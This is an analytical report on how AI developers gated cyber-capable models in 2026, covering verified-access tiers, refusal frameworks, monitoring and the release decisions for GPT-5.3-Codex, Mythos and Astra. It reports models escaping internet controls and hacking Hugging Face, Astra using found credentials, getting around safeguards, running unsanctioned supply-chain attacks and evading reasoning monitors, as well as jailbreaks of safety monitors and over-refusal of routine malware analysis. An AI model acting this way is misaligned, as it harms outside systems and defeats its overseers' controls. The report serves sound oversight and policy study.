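A developer that manages access needs a way to tell defenders from attackers. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that developers cannot do this reliably from the text of a request, because a researcher and a criminal can ask the same question and either can invent a respectable purpose. Verified facts about the user, such as an employer's confirmation that the person works there, are harder to fake. Wybitul proposes giving harmless answers without verification, requiring credentials matched to the risk for riskier ones, and refusing clearly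 harmful requests from everyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI began expanding the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of October and OpenAI's as of November.

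| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis and incident response | On its own, does not reduce refusals on Astra or newer models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals for advanced security testing; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
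| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities | No default cap on users; decision target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, but reviews currently take longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; no target |

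To get Defense Access, an individual must show Anthropic a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. Red Team Access also requires evidence of skill and legitimacy. An established testing firm can provide one recognised proof, such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

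OpenAI publishes fewer detailed conditions. It considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Approved users must turn on the reduced refusals and may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. In its own test, OpenAI gave its models requests to chain exploits together, bypass logins and gain higher privileges. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95 per cent. Blue approval therefore made almost no difference to these advanced requests, but the figures do not measure its effect on the more ordinary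 defensive work for which OpenAI designed it.

Verification works best against amateurs and opportunists, at levels OC1 and OC2 of RAND's scale. They would have to give up their anonymity, and few could produce a client reference or two certified testers. A criminal gang could get around verification by registering a company and waiting a year, bribing an employee of an approved firm, or stealing an account. To guard against account theft, Anthropic's Defense Access requires a second login factor, such as a code or a physical key. Organisations must also replace their software's digital keys to the model at least every seven days. The higher tiers add background checks and require devices the organisation controls.

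An intelligence service could meet even these conditions by working through a genuine security company. Verification would still give the developer a name, a stated purpose and a record of use, which could help investigators afterwards. The group behind the Claude espionage campaign only had to claim that it worked for a legitimate firm. With verification, such a claim alone would no longer get a user fewer refusals. Verification does much less against the group's other trick, splitting the attack into tasks that look harmless, because unverified users can still get help with those tasks.

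### Deciding by the content of the request

The developer still has to decide which requests the model should answer, both for users without approval and within each tier. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for writing rules for these decisions. Most of the team work at Irregular, and AISI partly funded the research. The team had security experts write and label harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests. Whenever two similar requests seemed to deserve different answers, the team revised the framework's dimensions and categories to distinguish them.

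The experts ignored the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues show why with a request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them, and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused one version of the request and complied with another that differed only in its introduction.

The framework rates each request on five dimensions, three of which describe the help an attacker would get. Offensive Action Contribution is the share of the attack that the answer would complete, Technical Complexity is the expertise it would supply, and Offensive Risk is the harm if the attack went ahead. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer raises the chance of a successful attack, which the developer considers alongside the potential harm.

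On the benefit side, Defensive Benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security, and Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users is how often honest users ask for such help. Complexity also affects the benefit, because an expert answer can let a less experienced defender do work that would otherwise need a specialist. Linder and colleagues judge the danger from a single answer, since a few attacks cause much of the total harm, but they add up the benefit across all users. Refusing a common request therefore loses more total benefit than refusing an equally useful but rare one.

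Two users might ask a model about the file-sharing application from the ransomware example. One asks it to explain a flaw that the maker has already patched. The other asks it to break into a named accounting firm's live server through that flaw and copy the firm's client records. The ratings below are illustrative and use the framework's categories.

| Dimension | Explain the patched flaw | Attack the named firm |
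|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | Minimal | Full or near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical Complexity | Apprentice (1 to 3 years' experience) | Practitioner (3 to 10 years) |
| Defensive Benefit | Moderate | Negligible |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The strictest of the sample policies from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under this policy, a model would explain a flaw but refuse to help with an attack. A request for a working exploit, with no target named, would fall between these two cases. An engineer might need the exploit to check that a patch works, but a criminal could use it against firms that have not installed the patch. If the request were rated medium risk, the strict policy would rule it out, while a more permissive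 one could still allow it because of its defensive benefit.

The second request could also come from a tester whom the accounting firm has hired. The wording of the request cannot settle this, since a claim of permission would be easy to invent. The developer needs to verify the user, and ideally to see proof that the firm agreed to the test. Linder and colleagues accept this and suggest combining their framework with tiers of verified users, so that a developer can set a looser policy for a known testing firm than for an anonymous account.

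The framework distinguishes requests that attack-based catalogues treat as identical. MITRE ATT&CK assigns the same technique to making a program start automatically on a Windows computer and on a particular brand of network device. Many honest administrators ask how to do this on Windows, and antivirus software is likely to detect abuse. Doing it on the network device takes more expertise and is less likely to be detected, so the experts rated its risk higher.

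The ratings still depend on judgement. The experts disagreed about how much experience one password-extraction task requires, and Linder and colleagues recommend using data instead of opinion to estimate how often honest users ask for something. They also do not say how software would rate requests automatically, which a service with millions of users would need. The most serious limitation is that the framework assesses each request separately, so a patient attacker can collect many acceptable answers and combine them.

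### Classifiers, monitoring and staged release

Classifiers apply such rules while the model is running. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, Anthropic's real-time safeguards block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. They also block high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but verified users can get those blocks lifted. Because the classifier makes a separate decision from the model, it can still block a request when an attacker has talked the model out of refusing.

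Even an accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose users send a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91 per cent of the blocked requests are legitimate. If verified users sent four-fifths of those legitimate requests and were exempt from blocking, the number of wrongly blocked requests would fall to 1,998. The classifier would still block 950 malicious requests, provided no attacker had passed verification.

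There is little evidence from practice. Anthropic warns that even approved users may have permitted work refused or blocked while it reduces false positives. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, its earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 per cent through Red, although OpenAI had intended it for such work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude Code refused to help its writer analyse malware hidden in a software package and pointed the writer to the verification programme. The malware stole login tokens from tools including Claude Code. A single account cannot show how common such refusals are, but malware analysis is routine work for defenders.

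Monitoring addresses attackers who split up a task, because a developer that keeps records can look across many requests and accounts for a pattern that no single request reveals. Keeping those records reduces privacy, especially for companies whose questions describe their own weaknesses. Anthropic requires most participants in its programme to let it retain their data. Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud platforms that offer Claude, does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. OpenAI's controls on GPT-6 Cyber include checks for actions that exceed the user's permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

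Staged release limits the damage if the other safeguards are weaker than the developer thought. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest of that tier. If an early customer bypasses the safeguards, the developer can fix the problem while few people have access. But a small group of vetted professionals may never try what a determined criminal would, so a first stage without incidents is limited evidence that a wider release is safe.

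### Does gating leave small defenders exposed?

Critics argue that these controls mainly help organisations that were already well protected. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating and security officer of the security company Aisle, accepts that restrictions leave fewer people able to carry out sophisticated attacks, but argues that they hurt defenders more. A large company can hire more people to make up for a missing tool, but a small firm or public body cannot. She compares the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mostly delayed defenders.

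Some features of the current programmes support her view. OpenAI lets approved companies, including Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, build its cyber models into their own services. IAPS observes that federal agencies and critical infrastructure appear less involved than technology firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Individuals cannot apply for Red, the higher tier, so an independent researcher's skill is not enough to gain access.

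The gap is smaller for everyday defence. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Blue, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. That is fast for planned work but slow for a company with an intruder already in its network, so a small organisation would need to apply before an incident. Anthropic's rules also let an approved security company use Claude on a customer's behalf and deliver finished results that its staff have checked. The accounting firm could benefit this way without applying for access or learning to use the model.

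Defenders who are allowed to use a model may still be unable to afford it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that defenders may be unable to pay for the best AI across all their systems, while attackers need only pay to attack one part. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 potential flaws it covered. A hospital could not pay for a search like that on every program it runs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page says the company is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, which would reduce this barrier for those who receive them.

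Supporters of gating reply that small organisations can benefit without access of their own. These organisations use software written by others, so if the makers of browsers, operating systems and cloud services get a powerful model first, they can fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing early users partly by reach, since one provider that manages security for thousands of customers can protect them all. They also suggest considering the consequences of an attack, which would favour energy and water operators even if they serve fewer organisations. GPT-6 Cyber offers some evidence that the approach can work. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, has released fixes for many of them.

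The reply is strongest for flaws in widely used products that update themselves. A small firm that runs Firefox gets the corrected version with almost no effort, but it gets no such help with a badly configured server, a stolen password or an attack in progress. Even for flaws, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* finds that trusted access helps when defenders also quickly prioritise and repair what the models reveal. Developers therefore have a better case for restricting the discovery and exploitation of new flaws than for restricting malware analysis or incident response. Their lowest tiers largely reflect this difference. OpenAI's newest models are an exception, because Blue does not make them refuse an individual defender less often, even on ordinary tasks.

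Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that a head start has other drawbacks. It delays benefits for everyone outside the group and makes a developer's claims about its model harder for outsiders to check. They argue that governments should pay for engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, because access is of little use to an organisation with nobody to act on the results.

### Once the weights are public

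All these controls require the user to go through a system that the developer or its partners run. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computers, the developer has no account to verify and no record of use to examine. The user can remove any separate classifier and train the model further to remove its refusals. A licence can forbid cyberattacks, but a criminal gang will ignore it. Companies that host open-weight models for others can add their own checks, but an attacker can choose a host without them or rent the hardware directly.

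A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. Wybitul cites research finding that many removal methods hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and that developers struggle to remove one ability without damaging others. A model that has lost the ability to write exploits might also be less useful to engineers who need to test a patch.

Publishing a model's weights permanently puts every user in the Promote Access category, including those whom the developer would have denied. Restrictions on a model can also lose their effect when another company releases an equally capable open-weight model, which currently takes months on many cyber tasks. Of these measures, only staged release can leave lasting protection, because flaws that defenders fix during the earlier stages stay fixed on every machine that has installed the patch.

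## How were release decisions made for the most cyber-capable models of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic combined several of these measures in 2026, when their staff concluded that new models might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI relied on thresholds it had published in 2025. Anthropic had removed cyber from its safety policy in February, two months before it restricted a model because of its hacking ability. The table compares three decisions using the same four questions.

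| | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | GPT-6 Astra (August to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer state a threat model? | In outline: long campaigns by outside attackers | Barely: faster attacks if many people had the model | Yes: outside attackers, and the model acting without permission |
| Did it fix the threshold beforehand? | Yes | No | Yes, but not the safeguards that the threshold required |
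| What evidence did it use? | Passes on three internal tests; mixed results from outside testers | Zero-days that the model found in major operating systems and browsers | Exploit tests; expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| Did the response match the risk? | Partly: monitoring suits long campaigns, but testers got past the safeguards | Largely: makers of important software got the model first | Largely for misuse, less clearly for unauthorised actions |

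### GPT-5.3-Codex and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. It was the first model the company treated as High in cyber, the level at which it requires misuse safeguards before release. OpenAI had already written that it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future, in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model).

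OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the danger as sustained campaigns that combine several abilities over time, for purposes such as espionage, coercion or large-scale financial harm. It separates these from ordinary crime such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. The attack on the accounting firm would probably fall outside this threat model, no matter how many gangs carried out similar attacks. OpenAI also profiled the attackers but left the profiles out of the card, so outsiders cannot tell which groups it had in mind.

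OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers had always needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid discovery. It matched each skill to a test with a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold. A model that fails any test is below High, but OpenAI does not regard passing all three as enough to show that a model is High.

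GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, though its improvement was uneven. On OpenAI's cyber range it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, against eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. On capture-the-flag tasks it did no better than its predecessor. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, its success rate was 90 per cent, against 87 per cent. That is about three extra successes across 34 challenges with three attempts at each. The gain may still have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for High.

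Outside testers also disagreed somewhat. Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage attacks, while the US testing body CAISI saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High. The company's formal position was only that it could not rule this out.

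A "cannot rule out" rule requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model falls short of the threshold. This makes sense if a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. In an invented example, safeguards cost defenders $20 million a year and prevent $200 million in losses if the model really is High, but nothing if it is not. They are worth having if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the model is High. If the developer could prevent the same losses only by withholding the model, at a cost of $90 million, the chance would have to be above 45 per cent. The same doubt may therefore justify safeguards such as monitoring without justifying a refusal to release the model.

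OpenAI does not say how unlikely it must be that a model has reached a threshold before it counts that threshold as ruled out. The rule will apply more often as models saturate the tests. Unless OpenAI keeps writing harder tests, it will end up treating every new model as High, whatever the model can do.

Much of the burden of these safeguards falls on security researchers. Anyone with an account could use the model's advanced cyber abilities at first, but people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep that access. OpenAI also sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24 per cent of the answers that its monitor flagged were high-risk or harmful, and the monitor missed 11 per cent of all the high-risk or harmful answers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, the measures should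 affect only a very small portion of traffic, but that could still include a large portion of security work.

The safeguards only partly matched OpenAI's threat model. OpenAI invited specialists to attack its monitor, and they spent 1,375 hours searching for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. They found six. AISI developed one in about ten hours, and it worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests when testers could try each up to 200 times. A group able to run a long campaign could easily spend ten hours on a jailbreak. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it expected its monitoring to catch users who got past the refusals. That expectation is reasonable for long campaigns, which give a monitor many chances to detect misuse, but less so for a group that needs only a single exploit.

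OpenAI did not apply the same caution to its own use of the model. Its 2025 framework appeared to require safeguards for internal use of any model at the High level. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the company called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant only models that are High in cyber and can also work for long periods without direction, which it calls long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for it. It treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards for internal use, although under "cannot rule out" the lack of a test would have been a reason to require them. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact, which it accepted was not adequate protection against harm.

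### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, which include Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, maintain software that many others depend on. Under their terms, they may use the model only for cybersecurity work. Ee and Kraprayoon had described a similar coalition in May 2025 that would let makers of important software find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

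Anthropic states in a footnote to Mythos Preview's system card that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy is the company's frontier safety framework, and Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the version adopted in February. The assessment covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and the automation of AI research, but not cyberattacks by people. Anthropic concludes in the assessment that catastrophic risks remain low.

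A finding of low catastrophic risk is compatible with refusing to make the model generally available, because Anthropic's policy concerns the most extreme harms, such as threats to human survival. A wave of break-ins could cost many billions of dollars without coming close to that level of harm. The policy therefore did not cover the danger that most worried Anthropic's staff.

The concern about Mythos Preview came from testing, which showed that it could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. AISI's results soon confirmed a large advance over earlier models. Anthropic describes the threat in much less detail than the ability. In explaining its decision, it notes that the skills that help defenders could also speed up attacks if the model were broadly available, but it does not specify an attacker, a target or an amount of harm. Anthropic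 also concedes that the model saturates many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and on reports from its own staff.

Restricting the model suits the danger well, because it gave the makers of widely used software a head start. The main problem is that no published rule required Anthropic to do this, so no rule set out what would have to change before it could lift the restriction. Someone who trusts Anthropic can see the decision as proof that the company does more than its policy requires, but a critic can reply that a safety policy is inadequate if it does not cover the year's most prominent cyber decision.

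Critics have also accused Anthropic of breaking a rule that did apply. Its policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an online forum, argues that the company missed its own deadline for publishing this discussion.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ee and Kraprayoon describe OpenAI's position as broader distribution with graduated safeguards, while Anthropic kept access to a small group. The two companies can reasonably disagree about how well their safeguards work, but if capability thresholds had decided these releases, models this close in ability would have been treated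 more similarly.

In June, Anthropic widened access by releasing a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. In October, the company introduced the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program and published conditions for each that other organisations can try to meet. This supplied some of the rules that had been missing in April, when Anthropic chose its own partners.

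### The Hugging Face incident

The Glasswing restrictions and OpenAI's February safeguards dealt mainly with outsiders who might misuse a model after its release. But in July, OpenAI's models caused harm during internal cybersecurity evaluations, when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. This was the attack that Hugging Face's security team later struggled to analyse because commercial models refused to help.

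OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI never intended the model for public use, and only a small number of its employees worked with it. A framework that focuses on the moment before release offers little protection against a model that is never released.

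The evaluation was also dangerous because OpenAI had removed some of the model's safeguards, as testers must to find out what a model can do. The company's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, so its threat model for released models may have been adequate. Its mistake was not considering what harm the test itself could do.

OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that strong cyber abilities could remove an obstacle to harm from internal use. But under its reading of the framework, many internal models needed no formal safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

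Staff also had warnings they did not act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the models' activity caused a failure in a shared service. The leaders who handled it did not know the models had been using the service to exchange messages, and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI needed a rule stating which behaviour must stop a test and who must stop it; a capability threshold would not have solved this problem.

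Outsiders have only a partial view of these decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, for an independent analysis. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings of May and June, which reveal the most about how OpenAI makes decisions.

Other organisations had similar failures. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In April, Anthropic had published a threat model for an AI model that misuses its access within an organisation. It mainly covered tampering with that organisation's own systems and decisions, such as altering the results of safety research, so it was a poor guide to attacks on outsiders during a test. AISI had its own incident on 28 July, when agents took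 unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Dunton quotes AISI's conclusion that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models. Since even a government institute that specialises in such tests cannot contain them reliably, the problem goes beyond carelessness at one company.

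The incident also matters for threat models of deliberate misuse. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A criminal group's agents could then share what they learned as they attacked.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its next major cyber decision less than three weeks after it had linked its agents to the attack. Astra had played no part in the incident, but on the night of 6 August staff concluded from early tests and expert opinion that they could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. The company published this provisional finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger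 encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of all uses of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. This is defensible, since the finding was provisional and the company specified the controls on the same day. But it had published the threshold 16 months earlier without saying which safeguards would be enough. It therefore had to choose them when development of a valuable model depended on them, which gave it a reason to choose standards it could meet quickly.

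OpenAI had separately paused some training because of the Hugging Face incident. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when the staff on call let an evaluation continue.

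On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI published three main kinds of evidence:

- **Known flaws.** Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities.
- **Recent flaws.** Astra might have seen the ExploitBench answers in training, so OpenAI built a test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that it found along the way.
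- **Expert-led attacks.** In a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The Critical threshold covers exploits for many hardened systems, or complete attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's published examples include attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, but no complete attack on an organisation. This evidence is strong but narrower than the definition, so OpenAI had to use judgement in making the designation. If OpenAI was wrong, its mistake created more work for itself. AISI later found that Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, which makes the designation more convincing.

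OpenAI released Astra two days later, after a delay of some weeks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version could do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits. Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

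This split is a sensible response to misuse. OpenAI restricted the ability that had led to the Critical designation and left most others available. It also made the model harder to trick. In a test of known techniques for getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that Astra doesn't refuse still have to get past separate classifiers.

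According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced functions to defenders in the Blue tier of its Daybreak programme once it was satisfied with the safeguards. In November, Blue approval alone still did not reduce Astra's refusals.

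### Unauthorised actions by Astra

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required its safeguards for a Critical model to cover harm that the model causes without any malicious user. Its evidence on this point is less conclusive. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack, adding decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

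OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff, with less clear-cut results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the evidence by the security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one case Astra found a password-like credential and used it to read workplace messages. In another it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is how much of the damage at Hugging Face began.

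On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, for example through a malicious update. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so these rates do not describe the product customers use. They still conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

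Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI had based its decoy test on the July incident, and a model can do well in the situation its developer has just studied and badly in another. On 9 September, before AISI published, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests did not establish reliability in other settings.

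Monitoring is the fallback, but it is also harder with Astra. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it had told the model to hide, which is different from a model hiding unprompted. Still, OpenAI released its most capable cyber model with monitoring that worked less well than it had on the previous model.

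### Commercial pressure and the pauses

In all three cases, the company that stood to earn money from the model also decided whether its safeguards were good enough. Critics of self-regulation expect such a company to relax its thresholds when they become expensive, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in the February 2026 version of its policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning was about what would happen if one developer paused while others did not.

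This argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause first. The argument also undermines the purpose of a commitment, which is to bind a company when competition gives it a reason to continue.

OpenAI's reinterpretation of its rule on internal safeguards has a similar problem. The company announced it in the system card for the first model that the stricter reading would have covered, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to choose that reading instead. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start, and the timing does not prove a commercial motive. However, the Hugging Face incident five months later suggests that the stricter reading would have been better.

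There is also substantial evidence that safety concerns slowed development and stopped a release. Axios noted in August that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI says that its new security measures were very costly and delayed its research. In late September it stopped training again, along with other work in which its most capable models used tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter during training. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

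These decisions suggest that commercial pressure does not always win. The shelved release is the strongest evidence, because a company loses more by holding back a finished model than by pausing training for two weeks, and because the decision followed a test result rather than an attack on another company. The August pause is weaker evidence because OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had broken into someone else's servers, and continuing as before would have created legal and political risks.

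The two companies also disagreed on when a pause is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its existing guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It adds that both companies were slowing or limiting some releases but neither was stopping. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short to show how long a developer would stay paused while a competitor sold an equally capable model. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August after deciding that it had met the requirements it had written for itself that month.

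## What do laws require, and who decides how much cyber risk is acceptable?

OpenAI could restart its training run on its own judgement because no law set a maximum acceptable level of cyber risk. Governments have begun to supervise such decisions, but mostly by requiring developers to write thresholds and follow them. The European Union can order a company to improve its safeguards or withdraw a model. California can fine a company that breaks its own published policy. The United Kingdom tests models but has no frontier AI law that would let it act on the results.

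### Cyber offence in the EU rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, known as models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the extra duties are to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

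The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to prove another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

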